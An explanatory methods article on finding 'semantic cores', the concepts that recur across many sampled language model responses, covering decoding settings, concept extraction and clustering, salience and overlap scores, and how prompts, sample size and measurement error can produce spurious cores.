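# Concepts that recur in every sampled language model response, and how to tell when they are artefacts

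## What is a semantic core, and why would anyone look for one?

A semantic core is the set of concepts that appear in every or almost every response when someone asks a language model the same question many times, in several wordings. Researchers look for such sets because a language model rarely has one fixed answer to an open question. A user normally sees only one of the possible answers, and whatever many of them have in common looks like better evidence about the model than any single answer could be. But a concept can appear in every response for reasons that have little to do with the model. For example, the person asking may have written it into the question, or the person counting may have counted several different ideas as one.

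### Why the same prompt gives different responses

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example in which the text "So long and thanks for" has only four candidates for the next word: "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program picks one at random, in proportion to these probabilities, and adds it to the text. If it picks "all", the model computes new probabilities for the word after that, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This repeats until the program picks a token that marks the end. The text the user types is the prompt, and the text the program adds is the response.

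The same prompt yields different responses because every step involves a random draw. "That" follows the opening about 8% of the time, and when it does, every later probability depends on it. One unlikely word near the beginning can therefore change the rest of the response considerably. Greedy decoding removes this variation by always taking the most likely token, so the same model and prompt return the same string every time. An earlier draft of the textbook chapter *Large Language Models* describes the resulting text as generic and often repetitive, which is why most people sample instead.

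A model's decoding settings are the rules that turn its probabilities into sampled text, and the two that matter most here are temperature and top-p. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a value below 1 makes the likely tokens likelier and a value above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, restricts each draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough of them for their probabilities to add up to at least p. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. With the temperature at 1 and top-p at 0.9, "that" is excluded because the probabilities of the other three words already add up to 0.92. Lecture slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* compare continuations of "The city of Paris is". Greedy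 decoding gives "the capital of France", unrestricted sampling gives "accordion Tuesday gravel", and sampling with top-p at 0.9 gives "known for its stunning architecture".

Researchers cannot always choose these settings. According to OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores both temperature and top-p. According to a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally do not accept sampling parameters. Researchers can still collect many responses from such models, but they cannot vary the settings to test whether the recurring concepts depend on them.

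### What people hope to learn from repetition

A single response is only one sample from many possible responses, and people read too much into it. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on people trying to improve a prompt, in which some stopped as soon as the behaviour they wanted appeared once and others dropped a promising prompt after one failure. Reif and colleagues also interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks. One complained that a given output from model A could just as well have come from model B. Another, before she could query the model with code, had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find rare behaviour.

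People look for what a model's responses have in common for different reasons, and one is to examine the model's knowledge. In *Visualizing textual distributions of repeated LLM responses to characterize LLM knowledge*, Brath, Bradley and Jonker (2023) issued the same prompt many times and compared the responses. When the task was to complete a known text, they lined up the completions to see which words matched exactly. For general topics, they turned the responses into mind-maps showing the extent of the model's knowledge.

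Other researchers are interested in opinions and values. In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) collect ranked lists of answers from several models and compare the concepts in them. They cite earlier findings that the opinions in model outputs cluster toward Western viewpoints. They also describe a practical worry they call false plurality, in which a user gets the same answer from several models and mistakes the agreement for several independent judgements.

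Repeated sampling also reveals habits that nobody would guess from one text. Reif and colleagues describe the case of "Elara Voss", a name that language models give to invented characters far more often than one would expect, although it appeared in no public records or published text before 2023. A user who asks for one character and gets an Elara has no reason to find the name odd until they generate a batch of made-up historical figures and see that most have the same first name.

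The most contested aim is to learn how a model describes itself. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) instructed models from three companies to attend to their own focusing, then asked what, if anything, the direct experience was. The descriptions were more similar across the three model families than the texts from any control condition. Berg and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic on open-ended conversations between two copies of its model Claude 4. The word "consciousness" came up in 100% of those trials. They say that none of this is direct evidence of consciousness, but they treat the convergence as needing an explanation.

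The instruction itself may explain some of the similarity. It began by telling the model to "focus on any focus itself", and the shared descriptions centred on attention and presence, so the models may have been repeating its vocabulary. A control prompt that named consciousness outright produced claims of experience in no more than 22% of trials for any model, so mentioning a topic was not enough to produce the claims. But that control concerns whether the models claimed experience, and it does not settle why their descriptions used similar language.

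### Concepts, prompt families and cores

The unit counted in a semantic core is the concept, a piece of content such as "trust" that counts as the same however a response phrases it. For example, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) includes ten responses to requests for a metaphor about time, from versions of two families of openly available models, OLMo and Tulu. One begins "Time is a river, quietly carving the depths of our lives", and another reads "Time is like a river, always flowing, never the same". The wording of these two differs considerably, but all ten responses contain the concept "river".

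Which concepts the same ten answers share depends partly on the researcher's choices. The river carves something in all six OLMo answers but in none of the four Tulu answers, so the shared concepts are "river" and "carving" if the researcher pools only the OLMo answers, and just "river" if she pools all ten. The researcher also chooses how broad a concept is. One researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. She got many different plots, all with a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and did not know whether to call them similar. Text has no agreed-upon units of variation, as Reif and colleagues put it, so whoever writes the codebook (the list of concepts into which extracted phrases are sorted before counting) has to decide how broad each concept should be.

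Research on the inner workings of models uses the word "concept" in a second sense, which is easily confused with the one used here. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines a concept as a description, in terms a person can follow, of a regularity that the model came to represent during training. That definition concerns the inside of the network, whereas a concept in a semantic core is something that a reader, or a program used in place of one, finds in the output. Counting outputs does not reveal the internal process that produced them.

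A prompt family is a set of prompts meant to ask the same thing in different words or contexts. If a concept depends on one particular phrasing, it should disappear when the phrasing changes. Wigler and Tsfasman, for example, put each of 100 questions to nine models in two templates. Both templates asked for 25 ranked answers, and the second also urged the model to push past its first instincts. They used three temperatures where the model allowed it and took five responses for each combination, for up to 30 responses per model and question. A family may still not be varied enough, because prompts that differ in every other way can share the one word a concept depends on.

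If n of the N responses to a prompt family contain a concept, that concept's share is n/N. The strict core is the set of concepts with a share of 1, meaning that they appear in every response. The soft core is the set of concepts whose share reaches a stated threshold, such as 80%. The strict core is brittle because another response can remove a concept from it but can never add one. A concept can stay in the soft core even if a few responses lack it, but someone has to choose the threshold.

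Whether a soft core contains anything can depend on its threshold. For *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a single prompt to collect 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. The river appeared in 604 of them (80.5%), and the next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%. No image is in the strict core. The river is the only image in a soft core with a threshold of 80%, and at 90% the soft core is empty. The arithmetic would be the same for a family of prompts.

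A spurious core is one that someone reads as a fact about the model when the prompts, the sampling settings or the measurement produced it. Its concepts may really appear in every response, but the reader is wrong about what that shows.

### The friendship example

The following case is invented. A researcher wants to know which ideas are central to a language model's picture of friendship, and writes four prompts:

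- What does a good friend do to support you?
- How do close friends support each other?
- What kind of support makes a friendship last?
- Describe a friendship in which both people support each other.

She samples five responses to each, 20 in all, and marks which concepts each response contains. She counts phrases such as "you can tell her anything" and "he keeps his word" as "trust", along with the word itself. "Support" and "trust" each appear in all 20 responses, so they form the strict core. "Humour" appears in 9 (45%), so it is outside the strict core and outside any soft core with a threshold above 45%.

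In the friendship example, "support" and "trust" appear in 20 out of 20 responses, and there are at least five possible explanations. The model may have a view of friendship in which support and trust are central and humour is an extra. There may also be an error in the counting. Wigler and Tsfasman give three explanations for a single open-ended response that apply here too. The question may be tightly constrained, its wording may contain a cue, or the answer may be a common default that the model sometimes departs from. These explanations can combine, and "support" and "trust" may have different ones.

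1. The question allows few answers. Ask for the capital of France and every sound response contains "Paris", which is a fact about France. Among the 100 questions that Wigler and Tsfasman used, the ones with the narrowest range of answers included requests for a name and requests to paraphrase a given text. Perhaps nobody, human or machine, can write a sensible paragraph on how friends help each other without bringing in trust.

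2. The prompt supplied the concept. All four prompts contain the word "support", and a response that takes up the question will tend to take up its words. A prompt can also have a less direct effect, if talk of support makes neighbouring ideas more likely even where no word is repeated.

3. The concept is a generic default or a product of the decoding settings. A default is the answer a model gives most often when the prompt leaves many answers open, as "Elara" is for invented characters. Low temperature and tight top-p favour whatever is already likely, so a concept that would appear in most responses under looser settings may appear in all of them under strict ones.

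4. The measurement created it. The researcher put "he keeps his word" under "trust", and someone else might have put it under "honesty" or "reliability". With a broad enough category almost any text about friends will qualify. Automatic measures have a related weakness: Schaeffer and colleagues found that a fifth or more of the pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt still passed the similarity score that earlier researchers had taken as a sign of convergence.

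5. The concept is a stable feature of the trained model. This is what the researcher hoped to find, and it is not far-fetched, since Wigler and Tsfasman could usually tell which of their nine models had produced a set of lists from the concepts in them. The line between a stable feature and a default is thin, because training produces both. A mere default should give way once the prompt asks for something less obvious. If "trust" is a stable feature of this model's answers about friendship, it should survive that request, and it should also survive new wordings without "support", other decoding settings and a codebook that somebody else has drawn up.

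## How are concepts extracted and the shared ones identified?

To find a semantic core, a researcher turns a collection of texts into a table of the concepts in each one. In the friendship example, she read 20 responses and marked the concepts herself. That takes too long with thousands of responses, so researchers use programs for most of the work, but the steps are the same. The researcher collects the responses, decides how much text counts as one item, extracts the items, merges those that mean the same thing into a codebook, fills in the incidence table (one row per response, one column per concept) and measures the overlap. A choice at any of these steps can affect whether a concept ends up in the core.

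CHOIR (Collective Hierarchically-Ordered Inquiry Responses), the method that Wigler and Tsfasman used on their nine models, includes every step. Their work is a preprint from a company, LoveMind AI. They released their analysis scripts and summary data but not the raw responses, so outsiders cannot extract the concepts from the same texts in a different way.

### Asking for lists

Wigler and Tsfasman count concepts in sampled output rather than reading the model's probabilities directly, because those probabilities are for single tokens at one point in a text and not every provider releases them. To make the counting easier, they ask for ranked lists instead of ordinary answers.

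The technique, called free-listing, comes from cognitive anthropology, which studies how people in a culture organise what they know. To learn what a community knows about medicinal plants, for example, an anthropologist asks many people to name all the ones they can think of, without offering them categories of her own. Wigler and Tsfasman cite *Systematic Data Collection*, a 1988 book by Weller and Romney, but the practice is older. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane's *AnthroTools* (2017), which describes software for analysing such lists, puts the method's history at nearly half a century. Researchers have used it to collect the animals people know, English colour terms, plants that treat intestinal worms, and the things people think gods like and dislike. They assume that an item is more important to the shared understanding of a subject if many people name it and name it early.

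The respondents in CHOIR are nine language models, none of which used extended reasoning. Each model must rank its 25 answers to a question from the one it holds "with greatest confidence or depth" to the one it holds with least, and may write "N/A" for the rest if it runs out of solid answers. Each model produces up to 30 lists per question, so the nine models together produce up to 270 lists (6,750 items) per question and up to 27,000 lists over all 100 questions.

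In ordinary free-listing, anthropologists record items in the order a person thinks of them and take an early mention as a sign that the item came to mind easily. In CHOIR, the model is instructed to rank concepts by confidence, so a concept's position partly reflects how the model carried out that instruction.

A concept that appears in every list of 25 answers may still be missing from most ordinary responses. For example, a user who asks one of the questions, "Name one meaning of life", gets one answer, but a list of 25 will include ideas that a user would hardly ever see. The lists also depend on the template. For 65 of the 100 questions, more than half of the concepts from the template that asked for more than first instincts did not appear with the plainer template.

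### Choosing the unit and extracting it

CHOIR treats each numbered entry in a response as one item. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, run at temperature 0, copies the entries and their ranks into a structured record. It does not split entries at commas, and it stores any justification separately.

Wigler and Tsfasman give an example from a question about what a person should know before taking a medicine for the first time. One model's second entry was "The correct dose and dosing schedule", followed by a few words on how much and how often, and all of this became a single item. The model also explained that too low a dose works less well and that an overdose can be dangerous, but this was in the justification, so the danger of an overdose does not count as a concept in that response. If a researcher had split the entry, "dose" and "schedule" would have been two concepts, and either could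 then appear in a response without the other.

The 100 questions come from Infinity-Chat 100, a set of real user prompts from earlier work on how similar models' answers are. The rule suits questions with short answers, but some ask for much longer texts, such as a 50-word story about a colourful toad on an adventure. If a numbered entry contains a whole story, that story becomes one item, and a pond that appeared in every story would have no column of its own. CHOIR can therefore count anything from a single word to a whole plot as a concept.

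Ordinary prose has no numbered entries, so the researcher has to tell the extractor what to look for. Suppose a response about friendship contains the sentence "You can tell her anything, and she will make you laugh about it". An extractor told to find one theme per sentence might return only "trust". If it is told to find every quality of a friend, it should also return "humour", and the share of responses counted as containing humour will rise even though the responses are the same.

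### Merging paraphrases into a codebook

The extracted phrases rarely match word for word, so someone has to decide which express the same concept. In research with human respondents, people usually do this by reading. For *Health Equity in the Veterans Health Administration From Veterans' Perspectives*, two investigators merged words with a common root, such as "frustrated" and "frustrating"; synonyms, such as "happy" and "glad"; and similar ideas, such as "excellent doctors" and "professional in their craft". They brought in a third investigator as a check. The first two kinds of merger are fairly safe, but the third needs judgement, because a patient can find a doctor professional without finding her excellent.

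CHOIR replaces this reading with a calculation of distances. An embedding model turns each item into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space, and texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby points. A clustering program, HDBSCAN, then treats each dense region of points as one concept. Wigler and Tsfasman set the minimum cluster size to five items and the distance below which the program stops dividing clusters to 0.3. They build one codebook per question and use it for all nine models, so that "trust" from one model and "trust" from another go into the same column.

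Two items therefore count as the same concept if they lie in the same dense region. They need not be close to each other, because a chain of items can connect them. For example, "keeps his word" may be near "is reliable", which may be near "turns up on time". The codebook also discards differences within a region, including disagreement, because contradictory statements about the same subject can have nearby points. HDBSCAN leaves isolated points out of every cluster, so an idea that only three or four items express gets no column. This hardly affects a search for the core, but it matters more for rare answers, which Wigler and Tsfasman also wanted to find.

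Merging items can make a concept appear more than once in the same list. If "keeps secrets" is first in a list and "keeps promises" is third, and both go under "trust", then trust appears twice. *Parental perspectives on children's social learning in four cultures* sorted parents' answers into 27 categories and counted only the first mention of each category in a list, because repeats would have inflated the scores. The software by Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane also allows the average or the sum of the repeated mentions.

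### Scoring the concepts

The researcher can now fill in the incidence table. To find a strict or soft core, she only needs to mark which concepts each response contains. If the responses are ranked lists, she can enter each concept's rank instead, which preserves more information. The table below does this for three invented four-item lists about friendship. Its last two rows give each concept's share and a score called Smith's S.

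| | Trust | Honesty | Loyalty | Support | Humour | Patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | 1 | 2 | – | 4 | – | 3 |
| List 2 | 2 | – | 3 | 4 | 1 | – |
| List 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| Share of lists | 100% | 67% | 67% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Smith's S | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Smith's S takes its name from J. Jerome Smith, who published on computing it in 1993. It combines how many lists contain a concept with how high the concept stands in them. In a list of L items, a concept at rank R scores (L − R + 1)/L, so the first item scores 1 and the last scores 1/L. A list without the concept scores zero. Smith's S is the mean of these scores over all N lists:

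S = (1/N) × Σ (L − R + 1)/L

Trust ranks first, second and fourth in three lists of four items, so it scores 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Their average, S, is 0.67. Humour ranks first in one list and is absent from the other two, so it scores 1, 0 and 0, and its S is 0.33.

It is important to divide by all the lists, not only those that contain the concept. In sample data from Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane, 20 people list fruits. The two who name peaches put them near the top, and the average score in those two lists is 0.875, the highest such average of any fruit. Over all 20 lists, peaches have an S of 0.0875, the lowest of any fruit. Apples, which 15 people name, have an S of 0.57.

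Published versions of the formula differ enough to change the result. The one in *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* leaves out the +1, so an item in last place scores zero, as if nobody had mentioned it. In the invented table, this would lower the score for trust from 0.67 to 0.42. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* adds a step that rescales each person's scores to sum to one, because otherwise people who write long lists contribute more to the totals. Values of S are comparable only if the researchers computed them the same way.

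### Strict, soft and graded cores

Each definition of the core gives a different set of concepts in the invented table. A strict core contains only trust and support, the two concepts in all three lists. A soft core with a 60% threshold also includes honesty and loyalty. Keeping every concept with an S of at least 0.4 gives trust, honesty and loyalty, but excludes support even though it appears in every list.

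Support drops out because S combines how many lists include a concept with how high it ranks in them. Support and humour have the same S, but support appears near the bottom of every list, while humour appears at the top of one. The contrast is greater with longer lists. With 25 items per list, a concept that comes last in every list has an S of 0.04, which is lower than the 0.05 of a concept that comes first in one list out of 20 and is absent from the rest. A high or low S is therefore no evidence of whether a concept is in every response.

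Graded salience is less brittle than the strict core, and it also separates the ideas that models put first from those they add to fill up a list. But defining a core still requires a cut-off. Researchers in the Kiribati study, which had 399 respondents, plotted the foods from highest to lowest S and set the cut-off at the elbow, where the steep fall flattens into a long tail of foods that few people had named. *Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius* shows only the items with a score above 0.10. The guidance on freelisting interviews gives a list of manageable length as one of the aims, so a cut-off may be partly for readers' convenience.

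Smith's S also requires the concepts to be in a meaningful order. A ranked list has one by design, but an essay may save its main point for the end or first mention it in passing. For ordinary prose, a researcher can use the order of first mention, but this measures where a concept appears, which may not reflect its importance. The share of responses that contain a concept does not depend on order, so it is the safer measure for most sampled text.

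### Comparing whole rankings

A core lists the shared concepts but does not measure how similar two models are overall. To measure that, Wigler and Tsfasman rank each model's concepts by salience and compare the rankings with rank-biased overlap (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010), which gives more weight to agreement near the top.

Rank-biased overlap compares the top item of two rankings, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. At each depth, it calculates the proportion of items that the two sets share. The score is a weighted average of these proportions, and a number p between 0 and 1 controls how fast the weights shrink with depth. Wigler and Tsfasman use p = 0.9, so the weights are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, each 90% of the one before. The first ten depths carry about 65% of the total weight.

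Suppose one model ranks "trust, support, humour" and another ranks "support, trust, honesty". The top items differ, so the proportion of shared items at depth one is 0. At depth two both sets contain trust and support, so the proportion is 1. At depth three the sets share two of three items, so it is 0.67. The weighted average of the three proportions is 0.53. If the second model had ranked the same concepts in the order "trust, support, honesty", the proportions would have been 1, 1 and 0.67, and the average 0.90.

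The scores in CHOIR are much lower than in this example. For each question, Wigler and Tsfasman average the overlap across all 36 pairs of the nine models. They then sort the questions by width, meaning roughly how many different answers a question allows. The mean overlap was 0.239 for the 24 narrowest questions and 0.031 for the 13 widest. Some of that gap follows from the definition of width, because the width score falls as the overlap rises. The score also rises with the number of concepts in the codebook, which does not depend on how well the models agree, but a question with a mean overlap of 0.35 or more gets a width of zero however many concepts it has.

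Rank-biased overlap does not show which concepts two rankings share, and a value of 0.239 is hard to interpret alone. Wigler and Tsfasman therefore divide the observed overlap by the mean overlap in shuffled data to get the signal-to-chance ratio. They also count how many of the concepts closely resemble words in the question.

### Merging by spelling

Other designs define "the same concept" differently. In *DecompressionLM*, Hong and You (2026) merge phrases by spelling. They wanted to find out what range of concepts a model can produce in a field such as American law, and how much of that range remains after engineers compress the model. They told the model to list legal concepts as keywords, one per line and without explanations, and to begin anywhere.

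Hong and You chose the responses using a fixed sequence of numbers instead of drawing them at random. All the texts a model might write can be laid end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a length equal to its probability, so that any number between 0 and 1 picks out one text. The sequence covers the line evenly (1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8 and so on). Likely texts still come up more often, but another researcher with the same model and settings can follow the same sequence. Because no response depends on another, many computers can generate them in parallel. The main experiments used 8,192 responses per model, each at most 16 or 32 tokens long, which leaves room for only a few concepts in each.

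The program then converts everything to lower case, removes punctuation and turns plurals into singulars. To compare two phrases, it counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one into the other and divides by the length of the longer one. If the result is about 10% or less, the phrases count as one concept, and the first spelling encountered becomes its name. "Contitutional law" needs one added letter to become "constitutional law", which is 18 characters long, so the rule merges them. The list for one model, Gemma 2 9B, contains a concept named "contitutional law".

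Spelling is a poor guide to meaning. The same list has "standing" (255 times) and "standing to sue" (57 times) as separate concepts, although in a bar exam both refer to the right to bring a case. The rule can also merge opposites if the phrases are long enough. "Admissible hearsay evidence" and "inadmissible hearsay evidence" differ by two letters out of 29, which is within the limit. But anyone can check by hand why two phrases were merged, which is much harder with points in an embedding space.

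The result is a graph that links two concepts if they appeared on neighbouring lines. Unlike an incidence table, the graph shows which ideas follow one another. Hong and You treat the links as weak signals of association. But the graph pools all the responses and no longer shows which response contained which concept, so nobody can work out a core from the graph alone.

Hong and You do report a core, but they define it as the concepts found in all eight runs of their extraction. Each run used 2,048 responses and a shifted starting point. For the uncompressed version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the core had 42 concepts, while an average run found 163. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the core had 268 concepts and an average run found 1,838. On average, two runs shared 34% of their combined concepts for Qwen and 18.5% for Llama.

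A concept passes this strict intersection if it appears in just one of the 2,048 responses in each run, so it can be absent from almost all of them. Even the most frequent concept in the published Gemma list, which the program recorded as "statue of limitation", occurs only 440 times in 8,192 responses, or about 5%. A core of this kind shows which concepts a model reliably produces given enough samples. It does not show that the model can hardly avoid them.

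### Grouping by mutual entailment

Research on uncertainty offers a stricter test of sameness. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to estimate a model's uncertainty about an answer. The researcher samples several answers to one question and groups those with the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero if all the answers fall into one group and rises as they spread over more groups.

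Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, meaning that anyone who accepts one must accept the other. A language model judges this for each pair, taking the question into account. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "It's Paris" entail each other. "A city in France" does not belong with them because it does not entail "Paris", even though "Paris" entails it.

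Grouping whole responses by entailment works well for short factual answers but badly for finding what long answers have in common. For example, "Friendship rests on trust and humour" and "Friendship rests on trust and patience" go into different groups because neither entails the other, so trust is not counted as a shared concept. To find shared concepts, a researcher has to split the responses into single statements first and group those.

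Even then the concepts will be narrow. "A friend keeps your secrets" and "A friend keeps his promises" do not entail each other, so what the friendship researcher counted as "trust" would split into several narrower columns. Fewer of them would appear in all 20 responses, and the strict core could easily be empty. The test keeps contradictory statements apart, which an embedding may not, but it discards every relation weaker than equivalence, including the one between a general idea and an example of it.

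### Asking a model what the texts share

The quickest method is to give all 20 responses to a language model and ask which ideas they have in common, which requires no codebook. The model can recognise a theme even when the wording is very different, and it returns a short list in plain language.

When a researcher asks a language model which concepts a set of responses share, "the same concept" means whatever the model treats as the same while it writes its answer, and no written rule settles doubtful cases. She also gets no incidence table showing which concepts appear in which responses. If the answer is that all the responses emphasise trust, she cannot tell whether 20 of them do or 17, or which sentences led to that answer. She can ask for a count, but she has to check it against the texts. The answer is also sampled, so a second attempt may produce a different list.

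She can recover most of this by using the model's answer only as a draft codebook. She defines each proposed concept, then has a person or a model check every response for each concept separately and quote the passage that supports a yes. This takes longer than asking once, but it produces an incidence table that others can inspect. A concept enters the strict core only if it gets a yes in all 20 responses.

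## How much overlap can counting and measurement produce by themselves?

A concept can appear in all 20 responses even if the model doesn't always mention it. It may be common enough to have appeared in every response by chance, or the extraction may have added it to some responses or combined several different ideas into one concept. Other errors can keep a universal concept out of the core. All of this can happen even if the prompts contain no cue, so it helps to know how large these effects are before looking for causes in the prompts or the model.

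### The arithmetic of a full count

Suppose that each response contains a concept with probability p, and that the responses are independent. The probability that all N responses contain it is p^N. With 20 responses, a concept with p = 0.95 enters the strict core 36% of the time, and one with p = 0.8 about 1% of the time. The last row of the table uses the same formula in reverse.

| | 5 responses | 20 responses | 50 responses | 100 responses |
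|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.01 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| p = 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.005 | <0.001 |
| p = 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 95% lower bound on p after a full count | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

If p were below 0.86, a count of 20 out of 20 would happen less than 5% of the time, so 0.86 is the one-sided 95% lower bound. For N out of N, the bound is 0.05^(1/N), or approximately 1 − 3/N. The friendship researcher found "trust" in every response, but she cannot rule out that the model omits it about once in seven responses. To show with the same confidence that p is at least 0.99, she would need 299 responses, all containing "trust".

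The size of a core also depends on N. The expected number of concepts in the strict core is the sum of p^N over all the concepts in the codebook. Ten concepts with a p of 0.95 give an expected core of 3.6 with 20 responses, 0.8 with 50 and 0.06 with 100. One researcher could therefore report a core of three or four concepts while another, using the same model, prompts and codebook, reports an empty one only because they sampled more responses.

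A longer codebook makes it more likely that some concept will appear in every response by chance. If 40 concepts vary independently and each has a p of 0.8, any particular one has only a 1% chance of appearing in all 20 responses, but the chance that at least one does is 37%. The bound of 0.86 holds for a concept that the researcher named before she looked at the data. If she searched 40 concepts and then picked one that appeared in all 20 responses, a standard correction for multiple comparisons (dividing the 5% by 40) lowers the bound to 0.72.

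Longer responses raise p. Suppose that each sentence about friendship has a 20% chance of mentioning honesty, independently of the others. A response of five sentences then mentions it 67% of the time, one of ten sentences 89%, and one of twenty sentences 99%. The probability that honesty appears in all 20 responses is 0.04% if each has five sentences, 10% if each has ten, and 79% if each has twenty. Real sentences are not independent, so these numbers only illustrate the direction and possible size of the effect. The same arithmetic applies to the core that Hong and You computed, where each of eight runs pooled 2,048 short responses. If those responses had been independent random draws, a concept found in one response out of 500 would have had an 87% chance of appearing in all eight runs.

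Decoding settings also change p. A core therefore depends on the model, decoding settings, response length, codebook and N, so comparing the sizes of two cores makes sense only if these all match.

### Why 20 responses may count as four

The formula assumes that responses are independent, but responses to a prompt family are not independent if the wording affects p. The friendship researcher collected five responses to each of four wordings. Suppose that three-quarters of all possible wordings always lead to a mention of trust and the rest never do. If she had used 20 different wordings, with one response to each, trust would appear in all 20 responses 0.3% of the time. With four wordings, it appears in all 20 responses 32% of the time, because only four wordings have to be ones that lead to a mention of trust.

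In this extreme case the sample size is effectively 4, and the lower bound falls from 0.86 to 0.47. Sampling another hundred responses to the same four prompts would not raise it. In practice the wording will have only a partial effect, so the effective sample size is between 4 and 20. Even 0.47 is optimistic, because it assumes the four prompts are a random selection of wordings, when the researcher wrote them all and put "support" in each.

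*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of consistency. Repeatability is how similar a model's responses are when a question is repeated exactly, and reproducibility is how similar they are when it is reworded. A claim about a prompt family needs reproducibility, which a model can lack even if its repeatability is perfect.

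Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a fixed table of statistics about genes and asked them to select or rank genes from it, with ten runs per prompt. When asked for the top 20 among borderline cases, each model returned the same set in all ten runs. Riasat also compared two wordings of a request for a ranked top 20, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items in both lists by the number in either. The index was 1.00 for Claude (all 20 genes shared), 0.74 for GPT-5.2 (17 shared) and 0.08 for Gemini (three shared). Someone who repeated only one of the wordings would have found about 20 genes that recurred in every Gemini response, and adding the other wording would have reduced that number to about three.

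The two requests differed in emphasis, though, one on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect, so a model that changed its list may have been following instructions. Consistency was not a sign of accuracy either. In another ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and the invented names recurred from run to run.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test. It used factual and mathematical questions, and filtered the paraphrases with a language model and a program that checks whether two questions entail each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92–98% asked exactly the same thing. Decoding was deterministic, so sampling noise could not explain a change in the answers. Across 13 models, average accuracy usually differed by no more than 5 percentage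 points between the original questions and the paraphrases. Yet in up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, a model's answers did not all get the same label, such as "correct" or "incorrect". Individual answers can therefore change a lot while the average stays stable, and a strict core is sensitive to those changes.

### When averaging hides the effect of wording

Dalla Pria and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They put 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash 30 times each. They also rewrote each question in five ways that asked for different styles of reasoning, such as thinking step by step or starting from a prior belief, and ran each version 30 times. They scored the similarity of the responses' embeddings from 0 to 1. Gemini scored 0.968 for repeatability and 0.966 for reproducibility. GPT-5 scored 0.932 and 0.962, which, taken literally, means its answers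 became more alike when the question changed.

This is probably because the two scores measure different things. For repeatability, Dalla Pria and colleagues compared single responses with each other. For reproducibility, they averaged the 30 responses to each version and then compared the five averages. Averaging removes most of the random variation between responses, and they acknowledge that it may give higher scores than other methods.

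A rough calculation suggests that rewording the question made both models' answers less alike. If the wording had made no difference, GPT-5's averages should have scored about 0.997, but they scored 0.962. If responses to each version varied as much as responses to the original question, two single responses to different versions would score about 0.90, compared with 0.93 for two responses to the same question. For Gemini, the corresponding figures are 0.94 and 0.97.

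Even high similarity would not establish a core. All the responses to one question are about the same aspect of bird flu, so their embeddings are similar whether or not they share any particular point. The rescaling also gives even unrelated texts a score of about 0.5. GPT-5 gave longer answers to the reworded versions, averaging 2,580 tokens compared with 1,586, and longer answers alone would tend to increase the overlap a researcher finds by counting concepts.

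### Missed and invented mentions

The calculations so far assume that the incidence table is correct. Suppose that every response contains "trust", but the extractor finds it only 97% of the time. The probability that it finds "trust" in all 50 responses is 0.97^50, or about 0.22, so even a good extractor would usually drop a universal concept from the core. To keep the concept 95% of the time, the extractor would need to find 99.9% of the mentions. With a soft core that has a 90% threshold, the 97% extractor would keep "trust" more than 99% of the time.

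False mentions have the opposite effect. Suppose that 80% of responses contain "trust", and that the extractor never misses it but also marks it in three-quarters of the responses that lack it. The extractor then marks "trust" in 95% of all responses, and the probability that all 20 sampled responses are marked rises from 1% to 36%. An extractor given a codebook entry for "trust" may well make this error, since almost any act of kindness between friends suggests some trust.

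Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), three of the nine themes that human researchers found were missing from both of GPT-4o's analyses. This counts themes missing from a whole analysis, so it does not show how often an extractor misses mentions in single responses. In *Tell, Don't Show* (2025), researchers had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, retell literary passages and then looked for themes in the retellings. Among the 20 worst false positives, some retellings included facts about the book that were not in the passage. But in a few of the 20 cases, the human annotators had overlooked something that was there, so disagreement with a human is not always the program's error.

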